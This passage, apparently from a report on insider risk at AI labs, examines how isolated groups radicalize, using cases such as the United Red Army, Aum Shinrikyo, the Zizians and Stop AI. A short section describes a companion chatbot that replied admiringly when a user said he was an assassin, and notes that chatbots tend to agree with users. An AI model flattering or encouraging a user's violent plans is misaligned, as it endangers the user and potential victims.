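The process can make a group more reckless as well as more fanatical. If the employees most worried about safety resign from an AI lab, the remaining staff are less worried on average, and the next person to object has fewer allies. A manager who notices calmer meetings should find out whether the worried employees were persuaded or left.

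Yudkowsky illustrated the process with *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin predicted that a flood would strike on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. According to the book, committed members believed more strongly after the prediction failed and began seeking converts. Yudkowsky pointed out that one member walked out when no saucer came, and that the first people to leave are probably the skeptics.

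Newly unsealed records have badly undermined the book's account. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's papers to show that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Soon after the prophecy failed, Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night of the predicted flood, he announced that he had lost his faith and then dramatically recovered it. Martin then cheered up and wrote the message explaining why the flood had been called off.

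Kelly is less conclusive about what members privately believed. His evidence is partly that Martin's two main followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, did not promote the failed prophecy in later years, but he found no record that either formally gave it up. All three went on believing in messages from space. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports the objection that one discredited case does not overturn the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the book helped launch.

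The arithmetic of evaporative cooling does not depend on Martin's group, but her story is no longer evidence that a shock makes groups fanatical. Kelly cites studies of other groups that became smaller and less enthusiastic after their prophecies failed. He adds that scholars can easily find the groups that survived but seldom hear of those that fell apart. Perhaps a shock usually destroys a group and only occasionally leaves behind a hard core.

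### Contests to prove commitment

In 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, published a hypothesis that combined evaporative cooling with competition for status. He was trying to explain FTX and several high-demand groups with ties to the rationalist community, which the next section covers.

He starts with a fairly normal group organized around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing as much good as possible. Members who visibly live up to the standard win respect. If they feel insecure about their place, or are competing for scarce money or jobs, each has a reason to display a little more devotion than the others. People who find this exhausting leave, and those who stay then have to do more to stand out.

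In this account, a group can follow a standard that no member thinks is sensible, as long as each believes the others do. A programmer might privately think it absurd to work through her father's funeral, but do it because she thinks her colleagues would admire it. Her colleagues might all think it absurd too, but now feel pressure to match her example.

Who gets hurt depends on the standard that group members compete to meet. As Habryka notes, monks who compete in devotion may end up meditating all day, which does little harm to anyone else. Members of a group that admires bold action on a global scale could end up committing fraud or terrorism as they try to outdo each other. Secrecy makes this more likely because members can't ask outsiders whether their plans are sane.

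Habryka said he gave the hypothesis at most a 50% chance of explaining these cases, but it was still his leading guess. Some readers thought he underrated the role of ideas. They argued that the people who do terrible things are those who take a theory seriously, and that people who only want to fit in rarely do anything drastic. The hypothesis can't explain Theodore Kaczynski, who had no group to impress.

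Research partly supports the idea that insecurity draws people to radical groups. Scientific American's *Embracing the Radical* describes a study in which people who felt uncertain about who they were became more sympathetic to such groups. But Dolan (2025), in *Analysis of 20 million posts reveals how basic psychological needs drive activity*, reports that members of extremist chatrooms whose posts expressed agency and capability were more active and stayed longer. Perhaps insecurity draws people in and a new feeling of competence keeps them there, much as Kruglanski's theory of significance would predict.

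Demanding sacrifices from members can also strengthen a group without making it violent. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes that demanded more sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol or certain foods, tended to last longer. Hardly any of them were violent. Members who compete in self-denial become dangerous to others only when the group counts hurting someone as a sacrifice.

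### The United Red Army

In the winter of 1971–72, about 30 members of the United Red Army, a Japanese revolutionary group, hid from the police in mountain cabins northwest of Tokyo. By mid-February they had killed 12 of their own members. The sociologist Patricia Steinhoff reconstructed how this happened from survivors' accounts in *Death by Defeatism and Other Fables* (1992).

Two groups had merged to form the army, and each wanted to prove itself to the other. The Red Army Faction had robbed banks. The Revolutionary Left Faction had stolen guns and, in the summer of 1971, killed two deserters. Police had arrested the original leaders of both, so command had passed to Tsuneo Mori and Hiroko Nagata, who were less experienced.

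The first criticisms were petty. Mori's side complained that the others had come to the mountains without canteens, and Nagata's side complained that a woman in Mori's group wore a ring. The leaders then demanded that members examine their own faults aloud until they achieved a "communist transformation" that would make them fit to fight. Nobody could say what this transformation was or how to recognize it, so a member's confession might be dismissed as shallow, and a fuller one gave the group new faults to criticize.

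In late December, Mori introduced violence as a form of help, reasoning that a person beaten unconscious might wake up transformed. Everyone had to take part, and one victim's two younger brothers joined in beating him. The group then tied people up in the freezing cold, with little or no food, so they could continue to reflect.

The first victim died on December 31. Mori said the man had died of "defeatism" because he lacked the will to transform himself. This let the group keep its theory and blame the victim. It also made the beatings harder to stop, since anyone who called the death a killing would be accusing everyone in the cabin, including themselves. The leaders could now treat reluctance to hit a comrade as a sign of the weakness they were trying to cure. They later sentenced two victims to death and had them killed, without pretending to help them. Two of the dead were members of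 the leadership.

Steinhoff thinks that most of the participants were psychologically normal and that ordinary social processes led them to kill. The sessions resembled the encounter groups then popular in the United States, in which people confronted one another about their failings, except that people in the American groups could go home afterward.

Habryka's account of competition fits this case well, because the standard was undefined, the members were insecure, and they had to do more and more to prove themselves. Evaporative cooling fits the years before the purge, when arrests and exhaustion had reduced a large student movement to its most determined members. It fits the purge itself less well, because the moderates could hardly leave. The group had already killed deserters, and only a few members escaped. Group polarization may explain even less. Members who had doubts mostly kept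 quiet, so they may have taken part in killings without ever believing the killings were right. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, such members had reached the top of the action pyramid without moving up the opinion pyramid.

The purge ended when police closed in and arrested Mori and Nagata. Five of the remaining members took a woman hostage in a mountain lodge, and two police officers and a civilian died before the siege ended on February 28.

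### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was larger and wealthier, and its doctrine explicitly justified murder. Shoko Asahara founded it in Tokyo in the 1980s as a yoga school and turned it into a religion that combined Buddhist and Hindu ideas with predictions of the end of the world. On March 20, 1995, five of its members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

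The doctrine used the Tibetan Buddhist term *poa*, which refers to guiding a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth. Asahara extended it to killing. He taught that people who do evil store up bad karma and will suffer for it in future lives, and that an enlightened teacher can see this and knows when someone would be better off dead. Under the doctrine, having that person killed was an act of compassion toward the victim because it prevented further bad karma and sent the soul to a higher realm.

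Someone who accepts these premises can justify killing almost anyone, because the benefits all come after death, where nobody can check them. Only Asahara could judge a person's karma, so a follower's objection counted only as a sign that he was less enlightened. The argument from enormous stakes has a similar weakness when its benefits lie a million years ahead, although critics can at least ask its supporters for evidence about the danger.

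It is hard to tell whether the doctrine caused the murders or excused them. Asahara spoke in a 1987 sermon about killing on a guru's orders, before anyone in the group had died. In 1988 a follower died by accident during harsh religious training, and the leaders hid his death to protect Aum's reputation. They applied the doctrine a few months later, when they had another follower killed because he knew about the death and wanted to leave. In *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000), Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, treats the accident as a turning point.

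Highly educated people made and used the weapons. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a graduate degree in organic chemistry, developed the process for making sarin. Seiichi Endo, who had studied biology at Kyoto University, worked on biological weapons, and the physician Tomomasa Nakagawa helped with both programs. One of the five men who released the gas on the trains was a heart surgeon, and at least two others had studied physics at leading universities. They had been trained to test scientific claims, but they did not apply the same standard to Asahara's claims about karma.

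Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They found that the biological program had failed. Aum's attempts to spread botulinum toxin made nobody noticeably ill, and the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The chemical program did better, partly because Tsuchiya, who led it, was more skilled than Endo, who led the biological program, and chemical weapons were easier to make. But the sarin used on the subway was impure, and the attackers spread it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas.

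Danzig and colleagues attribute some of these failures to Aum's structure. Asahara could order a weapons program and pay for it without persuading anyone. But he gave the work to people he trusted instead of looking for the best experts, and a strict hierarchy gave subordinates little reason to point out that a project was failing. Isolation therefore made Aum less competent at killing, even as it made the group more willing to kill. Danzig and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because Aum's members kept going through accidents and years of failure and needed to succeed only a few times.

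The mechanisms described earlier explain only part of Aum's violence. Aum had around 10,000 members in Japan, and most knew nothing about the weapons. A small circle at the top carried out the murders on Asahara's orders, so the group's average opinion mattered much less than access to him. As in the United Red Army, leaving was dangerous. Followers in Aum's communes had given it their property and cut ties with their families, and its leaders abducted some of those who fled.

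### Engineers among violent extremists

Aum's scientists raise the question of whether technical people are unusually prone to extremism. The best-known evidence comes from Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who collected biographies of 404 members of violent Islamist groups for a 2009 article and extended the work in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). Of the 178 members whose field of study they could identify, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, a far higher share than among male graduates in the same countries.

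Gambetta and Hertog doubt that terrorist groups have so many engineers because they recruit them to build bombs. Engineers in these groups held all sorts of roles, and most bomb-making needs no degree. Engineers were also common in groups with no connection to each other, which is evidence against another explanation they considered, that a few engineers had recruited their friends.

They give more weight to frustrated ambition. From the 1970s, universities in Egypt and other countries produced many more engineers than the local economies could employ, and people who had worked hard for a prestigious degree found no suitable job. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find work, they were not overrepresented among extremists. This explanation is close to Kruglanski's theory of significance loss.

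Frustration does not explain why engineers were also overrepresented among jihadists who grew up in the West, where their prospects were better. Gambetta and Hertog therefore suggest that engineering attracts more people who like order, clear answers and firm boundaries between groups. They found engineers on the violent far right too, but very few on the violent far left, where graduates in the humanities and social sciences were more common. If they are right, engineers are more drawn to certain ideologies, not more extreme in general. The evidence about personality is indirect because it comes mainly from surveys of ordinary graduates, not tests of extremists.

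Very little of this applies to the staff of an AI lab. The researchers did not know the field of study for more than half of the 404 people, and journalists may be more likely to mention an engineering degree than a history degree. The people in the data were mostly men from the Middle East and North Africa, and many had poor job prospects, while AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world. Fear of extinction from AI also isn't clearly left-wing or right-wing.

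The 44% figure is the share of extremists who were engineers, so it doesn't measure how likely an engineer is to become an extremist. If one in a million graduates joined a violent group, and engineers were four times as likely to do so, only four in every million engineers would join.

### A chatbot as the only companion

Chatbots may give an isolated person some of what a closed group provides. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026), a review in *Personality and Social Psychology Review*, argues that advances in AI require psychologists to revise their account of how people come to embrace violent extremism. Most existing accounts of radicalization assume that other people supply the arguments and the approval. A chatbot can supply both at any hour, and many chatbots tend to agree with whoever is using them. Friends who argue with someone about a violent plan may stop seeing him,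 but a chatbot will not, so he can end up with only the chatbot to talk to. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 intending to kill the Queen, had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied admiringly. But he was also psychotic and had thought about such an attack before he started using the chatbot, so it may have encouraged a plan he already had.

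Conversation with an AI can also make people less hostile. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) found that after talking with an AI that asked them questions about their positions, people felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them and were more aware of the limits of their own knowledge. The effect probably depends on whether the AI questions its users or flatters them, and a lonely person choosing an AI companion may well prefer flattery.

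### Most intense groups harm nobody

Researchers noticed every group and person in this section because of the harm they caused. Monks, submarine crews and scientists wintering in Antarctica are also isolated, and many of them share a strong sense of purpose. Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory discussed in a later section, was far more cut off than any AI company. Atari told Medical News Today, in an interview about *Moral agreement in online communities can promote radicalization*, that he would not expect anything terrible from an online bubble of people who love green tea or classic cars.

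Habryka suggests that long-lived institutions are safer because dangerous institutions tend to destroy themselves before they grow old. A religious order that has lasted for centuries has probably developed rules that keep devotion from turning violent, even if nobody remembers why the rules exist. A new group with new ideals hasn't been tested by time, so its members have less evidence that it is harmless, though it may be.

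To find out what makes a group dangerous, researchers would have to compare violent groups with similar peaceful ones. Many Japanese student radicals criticized themselves in meetings during the 1970s, and many new Japanese religions had charismatic founders, but hardly any of them killed people. In both the United Red Army and Aum Shinrikyo, leaders had deserters killed before the worst violence began, so punishing people who leave is a plausible warning sign. But as with screening for radical opinions, most groups flagged this way would never turn violent, because so few groups do.

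Outsiders would still have good reason to help people leave isolated groups. An AI lab can similarly ask what an employee would lose by quitting. Someone who would lose her visa, unvested shares and all her friends in the same week may stay silent even if her team has never threatened her.

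## Violence and breakdown in communities concerned with AI

Staff at Leverage Research, an independent research organization with ties to the rationalist community, had a great deal to lose by quitting. Its researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialized with one another. Leverage provided their meals and transportation, handled their mail, and dealt with their mental health crises. Some of those who left felt helpless in the outside world.

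Leverage is one of three groups that Brennan describes in an article for the magazine Asterisk. The other two are Black Lotus, whose members accused its leader of abuse, and the Zizians, whom the authorities have linked to six violent deaths. Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, wanted to know why it had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups seem to have harmed nobody. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with the three groups and similar ones, and also spoke to people who knew the community in its early days.

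### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage's researchers were trying to build a complete theory of psychology, which they called Connection Theory. They used it to chart how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. They also practiced "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. This could do damage even when everyone meant well. For example, someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and then end the relationship.

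When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some researchers at Leverage took up bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons". The term was a metaphor at first, but many began to take the occult seriously. Even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about demons. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

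Former members of Leverage did not blame a single leader. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session, then have panic attacks at night from her own sessions. Some research teams stayed more or less normal to the end, but the teams kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not see how bad things had become elsewhere. Leverage was also reluctant to fire people, so it moved those who were doing badly or hurting others from team to team. Yudkowsky's advice to be slow to expel dissenters needs an exception for people like these.

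Black Lotus, a camp at the annual Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert, by contrast had a dominant leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan calls an alleged rapist. Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others about their motives. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took a long time afterwards to trust anyone.

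If a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others about it. Even if three told him that he was in the wrong, he would send a fourth, who agreed with him, to talk to the objector. The objector could easily conclude that everyone else was on Dill's side.

Dill also benefited from a smaller version of the argument from enormous stakes. He convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression. If that was true, no amount of their time, money or emotional energy was too much to spend on curing him. Nobody could check the prediction while he stayed depressed, and his followers could take each failure to cure him as a reason to try harder.

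### What kept other groups functional

Brennan asked people what they did all day. Members of the groups that went wrong described long, tense conversations about psychology and about one another. One remembered ten-hour discussions about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. People from Benton House, an early rationalist group house, had learned to drive, found programming jobs, written essays and played games.

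Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalist community. He lived at Benton House and believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. Brennan found much the same needs and beliefs in people who ended up in abusive groups. Blume became a programmer and now donates to charities that work on AI safety and global health. Brennan concludes that his life turned out differently because of what the group did with his idealism.

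The same difference appeared inside Leverage, where teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better than teams that spent their days examining each other's minds. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, seems to fit this pattern even though its business is psychology, because it tested most of its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped the ones that did not seem to help.

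Outside contact also mattered. One interviewee judged whether a project was a cult by whether its members regularly left the house, and the office if there was one. People usually find out that an idea is strange by mentioning it to someone who doesn't share it. The wider community sometimes made outside contact harder. Leverage's members got tired of defending their employer at parties and went to fewer of them. Some people were also freer to leave than others. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences in the same organization depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

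Many of the people who were harmed did not feel secure. They were often mentally ill, poor or unemployed, and many were transgender people whose families had rejected them. Some wanted to help prevent human extinction but lacked the skills for a job in AI safety, so they joined whatever project would take them.

Most interviewees named the group's beliefs as the main cause of the trouble. They thought isolation had made it worse but was not the main cause. Brennan connects this to rationalists' admiration for "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and for "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even if that requires breaking rules. A person with both habits and a mistaken theory can do a lot of damage. The same habits led many rationalists to take COVID-19 and the dangers of AI seriously before most other people did.

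The evidence for all of this is thin. Ten people is a small sample, and Brennan knew many of them, including former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Those ties probably made people more candid, but could also have affected Brennan's choice of people and generosity towards them. People who leave a group may also blame its ideas because that is less painful than blaming a friend or themselves.

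The article has no comparison group either. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that their scandals get more attention because the justifications are so unusual. To find out, someone would have to count abusive groups among, say, yoga studios or start-ups of a similar size. It is also unclear whether endless talk about feelings ruins a group, or whether members talk more about their feelings because the group is already falling apart.

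Practical goals also don't keep outsiders safe. FTX had millions of customers and dealt with banks and regulators every day, and Aum Shinrikyo's chemists had a clear external measure of success. Brennan's pattern may better explain whether a group is good for its members than whether it will hurt outsiders.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, who moved to the Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Outsiders coined the name, and the people it refers to do not use it or accept that they have a leader or are a group. They are vegans and anarchists who consider eating meat gravely wrong and believe that AI threatens all sentient life. They also believe that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders, and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake.

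Their most dangerous belief concerned how to respond to threats. According to Brennan, they held an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which they should always escalate when threatened. A more modest form of this idea has some merit. Suppose a bully can demand $10 from you, and a fight would cost you $100 and him $50. If he thinks you will fight with probability *p*, his expected gain from threatening you is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one in six. So if people know that you always fight, a calculating bully will leave you alone, and you never lose the $100.

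The reasoning fails when the other side doesn't know about the policy or won't be deterred by it. A police officer who stops a car doesn't know the driver's policy, and if the driver draws a gun, the officer will probably shoot, so the policy causes the fight it was meant to prevent. An interviewee who knew the group thought the size of the stakes had also distorted its members' sense of proportion, making a gunfight with the police seem no more remarkable than an argument about the dishes.

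By 2017 LaSota was gathering people to live on boats, and some of them later moved into trailers and trucks on land in Vallejo, California, owned by Curtis Lind. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and Lind sued. In November 2022, by Lind's account, several of them lured him out to fix a water leak, stabbed him about 50 times and ran a sword through him. Lind, who was 80, shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. On New Year's Eve someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another associate, Michelle Zajko, at their home in Pennsylvania.

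Lind survived and was due to be an important witness against his alleged attackers. On January 17, 2025, someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Three days later, Border Patrol agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying two of LaSota's associates, Ophelia Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut opened fire. Bauckholt and an agent, David Maland, died in the shootout.

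In February 2025, Maryland police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank after a landowner found them living in box trucks on his property, according to WTOP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026). WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that a year after Maland's death, seven people were in jail in three states awaiting trial. Pennsylvania prosecutors have since charged Zajko with killing her parents. Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities do not think she acted alone.

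| Case | Accused | Accusation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 (California) | Two associates | Murder of Borhanian, because their alleged attack led Lind to shoot her | Trial scheduled for January 2027 |
| Deaths of the Zajkos, 2022 (Pennsylvania) | Michelle Zajko | Two counts of first-degree murder | Charges filed June 24, 2026 |
| Killing of Lind, 2025 (California) | Maximilian Snyder | Murder | In jail awaiting trial, January 2026 |
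| Death of Maland, 2025 (Vermont, federal) | Teresa Youngblut | Killing a Border Patrol agent | Not-guilty plea; prosecutors seek the death penalty; hearing on the sharing of evidence, September 2026 |
| Gun used to kill Maland (Vermont, federal) | Michelle Zajko | Lying on the application to buy it | Case open, January 2026 |
| Maryland arrests (state) | LaSota, Zajko and Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offenses | Trial date set for February 9, 2026 |
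| Maryland arrests (federal) | LaSota | Possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive | Decision that LaSota will represent herself, November 2026 |

None of these charges against LaSota is for killing anyone. The federal case against her paused in 2026 when her lawyer said there was reason to think she was not mentally competent to stand trial. The judge ordered an evaluation, the Associated Press reported. By November 12 she was due to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). Courts do not let incompetent defendants represent themselves, so the judge had presumably found her competent.

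Brennan and the people interviewed are sure that the group's decision theory was behind the violence. They point out that members had argued seriously for the theory for years beforehand. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to see how she could have pressured him. But Brennan admits that anything written about the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask.

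The published facts are also consistent with more familiar motives. The group was in a dispute over rent before anyone attacked Lind. Zajko and LaSota became close partly through their grief over Borhanian's death. Prosecutors think Lind's killer wanted to stop him from testifying, which is a common motive for attacking witnesses and doesn't depend on decision theory. As with the engineer who copies a model after missing a promotion, the theory and the grievance may both have been necessary.

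Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of one of its programs because LaSota had behaved strangely at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after other staff raised concerns. In 2019 police arrested LaSota, Borhanian and others at a protest against a CFAR event. CFAR had a good reason to protect its participants, but LaSota now saw the people best able to argue with her on her own terms as enemies.

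Her associates also withdrew from their friends. Bauckholt and Youngblut had each cut off contact by mid-2024. Several people Brennan interviewed thought the main sign that someone had become a Zizian was a few months of silence, followed by a news story about a murder. Days before the Vermont shooting, a hotel employee reported two guests in black tactical clothing, one of whom appeared to be carrying a gun. Federal agents spoke to the guests and kept them under occasional surveillance, but this did not prevent the shootout.

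### An activist who left nonviolence

Sam Kirchner was much less isolated. He co-founded Stop AI, a small San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans because its members think such a system would probably kill everyone. Group members had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices as an act of civil disobedience and accepted arrest for it.

According to a statement from Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member in November 2025 who had refused to give him access to the group's money. He also made remarks renouncing nonviolence, and the member feared that Kirchner would buy a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group kept the money from him, told the police and expelled him.

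The group's members met Kirchner later on the day of the assault. They said he took responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done, and that they did not think he was an immediate danger. They were still in touch with him on the evening of November 20. The next morning they found his home unlocked and him gone. They warned the security teams of the major AI companies and then the public, although they knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that day. Journalists writing about the case in early December still did not know where he was.

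This is the group's own account, and the group had an obvious interest in distancing itself from Kirchner. But the account includes unflattering details, such as the members' belief that he posed no immediate threat. If it is accurate, his colleagues acted as a second person with control over something dangerous is supposed to act. One of them refused him and suffered for it, and the others supported the refusal. Because they shared his fear of extinction, Kirchner could not dismiss them as not understanding the stakes.

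The case also shows why expulsion is difficult. A group devoted to nonviolence can hardly keep a member who has attacked someone and disowned its main principle. But after he was expelled, his former colleagues were less able to notice or influence what he did next. Stop AI tried to solve this by staying in contact with him, which worked only briefly. It had also told the police and the companies, so other people were at least looking out for him when he vanished.

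### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the Texan accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, seems to have had weaker ties to other activists. He had posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international agreement to pause development of the most powerful AI. His lawyer said in May that he had been campaigning publicly and peacefully (Associated Press, 2026).

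Prosecutors say he prepared carefully. They allege that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses and told security guards at OpenAI he wanted to kill everyone inside, ABC7 San Francisco reported. He had checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, four days before the attack. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a young woman phoned the hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout for him, and that in June police were still trying to identify her in case she had helped him. He spent the night of April 8 in Redding, more than 200 miles to the north, and the authorities have not explained why.

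In April his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case a property crime at best, since nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it an attempt on Altman's life, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

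On May 5 Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. In June his lawyers were seeking mental health diversion, which allows some defendants in California to receive treatment instead of standing trial. At a hearing on July 8 the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis, but Ward said afterwards that the defense was not pursuing diversion for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

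If Ward is right about the psychosis, it would be wrong to say that an argument calmly led him to violence. But psychotic fears usually draw on ideas already around the person, and he had written about human extinction. That idea might explain why he chose Altman, but millions of people have heard it, and psychosis might explain why he was ready to kill over it. The list of addresses doesn't rule out psychosis, because people with severe delusions can plan carefully.

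Reports of the hearings do not mention anyone warning the police before the attack on Altman's home. The first people known to have stopped him were at OpenAI's offices afterwards. Two days later, a hotel housekeeper found a gun in a room registered in his name. Kirchner's colleagues had met him in person, argued with him about money and known where he lived. Users of a public chat server seldom know each other this well.

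### Whether talk of extinction incites violence

After the attack, some people in the technology industry blamed those who warn that AI will kill everyone. They argued that if you tell enough people that a few executives are about to end human life, someone will eventually try to stop those executives by force. PauseAI condemned the attack and rejected the charge. The group and its defenders reply that people will be frightened as long as the danger seems real, and that a peaceful movement gives them something lawful to do about it.

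The critics are probably right that a message can contribute to violence even if almost nobody who hears it becomes violent. Suppose 100 million people hear that AI may cause extinction, and this moves one in 50 million of them to attack someone. Critics could cite the two resulting attacks to show that the message is deadly, while campaigners could cite the other 99,999,998 people, who hurt no one, to show that it is harmless.

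However, the same would be true of almost any serious warning. People have committed violence over abortion, animal testing and climate change, yet few people conclude that these issues must not be discussed. If AI does threaten human life, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than the attacks would. Executives of AI companies have also signed a public warning about extinction, so critics who blame only activists are being selective.

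It also matters which parts of the argument from enormous stakes a speaker makes. Someone who says that extinction is likely and would be terrible has supplied the first two premises, but a listener still has to believe that violence would help and would be justified. A speaker who adds that the law is useless, or that some executive deserves whatever happens to him, comes much closer to supplying those premises too. Under American law, even this speech is criminal incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so.

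The claim that a lawful outlet keeps people from violence is hard to test. Kirchner had such an outlet and had helped to build it, and Moreno-Gama had one too, by his lawyer's account. So peaceful campaigning does not reliably prevent violence. But if it dissuaded 20 other people, journalists would have had nothing to report.

Group polarization gives some basis for the worry that a movement could make matters worse by gathering frightened people together. But a movement that tells its members every day never to use violence also polarizes them toward that rule, and it puts them among people who may notice when one of them changes. Stop AI's warning is the best evidence for this, though it is a single case. Without the group, Kirchner might have frightened nobody who could have alerted the companies.

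### Outsiders and employees

Neither Kirchner nor Moreno-Gama worked at an AI lab, so both had to approach the companies from outside. Guards and locked doors are reasonably good at stopping a man with a jug of kerosene, but they don't stop an employee with a valid badge from copying model files or altering a test report at his desk. His colleagues would not see him buy a weapon, since he needs none, or hear him threaten anybody.

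Unlike most of the people described here, employees have high salaries and respected jobs, and someone senior may listen to their fears. Many of the people in Brennan's groups had none of this. Employees have more to lose by breaking the rules, although someone who expects the world to end in five years may not care much about future income. Severe mental illness also occurs among well-paid people, but employers should not treat a diagnosis as a sign of radicalization.

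The way people noticed trouble probably does apply to AI labs. In Kirchner's case, the warning came from colleagues who shared his beliefs and had seen how he behaved. A lab's security department is unlikely to know that an engineer has stopped talking to his friends or started saying that the rules no longer matter. His teammates might know, but they will be reluctant to report him if they expect the company to fire him immediately, or if the same office investigates people who criticize management.

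Leverage is the closest of these groups to a workplace, and it harmed its staff without violence or a tyrant. Like Leverage, AI labs keep projects secret from other teams, though for good commercial and security reasons, and many employees find their friends and partners at work. But labs also have customers, who are soon disappointed if a model fails to write working code. By Brennan's standard, this contact with reality should keep a lab saner than Leverage was. However, customers can only tell the staff whether the product works, not whether building it is making the world safer.

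## Moral purpose inside organizations that build dangerous technology

An employee who believes her lab is making the world safer has a reason to break rules for it. The manager in the first section did so when she left a dangerous result out of her report to the release committee. She may have been one of the most committed people in the company, and her colleagues would probably have said so.

### Wrongdoing for the employer's sake

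*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Umphress and Bingham, 2011) defines unethical pro-organizational behavior as unethical acts that employees commit with the intent to benefit their organization, its members or both. Because intent is essential, the definition excludes both an accountant who makes an honest mistake in the company's favor and one who embezzles. Bingham gave BYU News the everyday example of lying to placate customers. *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extreme case, the Volkswagen engineers who developed a device that let polluting cars pass emissions tests.

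Umphress and Bingham suggested that this behavior grows out of attitudes that employers usually want. Employees whom the company has treated well feel they owe it something, and employees who identify with the company feel its successes and failures as their own. Either feeling can lead people to overlook what is wrong with an act that would help the company, much as in Bandura's moral disengagement. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies in which identification had a stronger effect among employees who also believed in returning favors.

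Identifying with an organization is, on average, only weakly linked to behaving unethically for its benefit. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of .19, so the two share less than 4% of their variation. *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used data from 20,957 people and found more of this behavior among employees who were satisfied with their jobs, had inspiring leaders, or had leaders who behaved this way themselves. It found less among people who considered being moral central to who they were.

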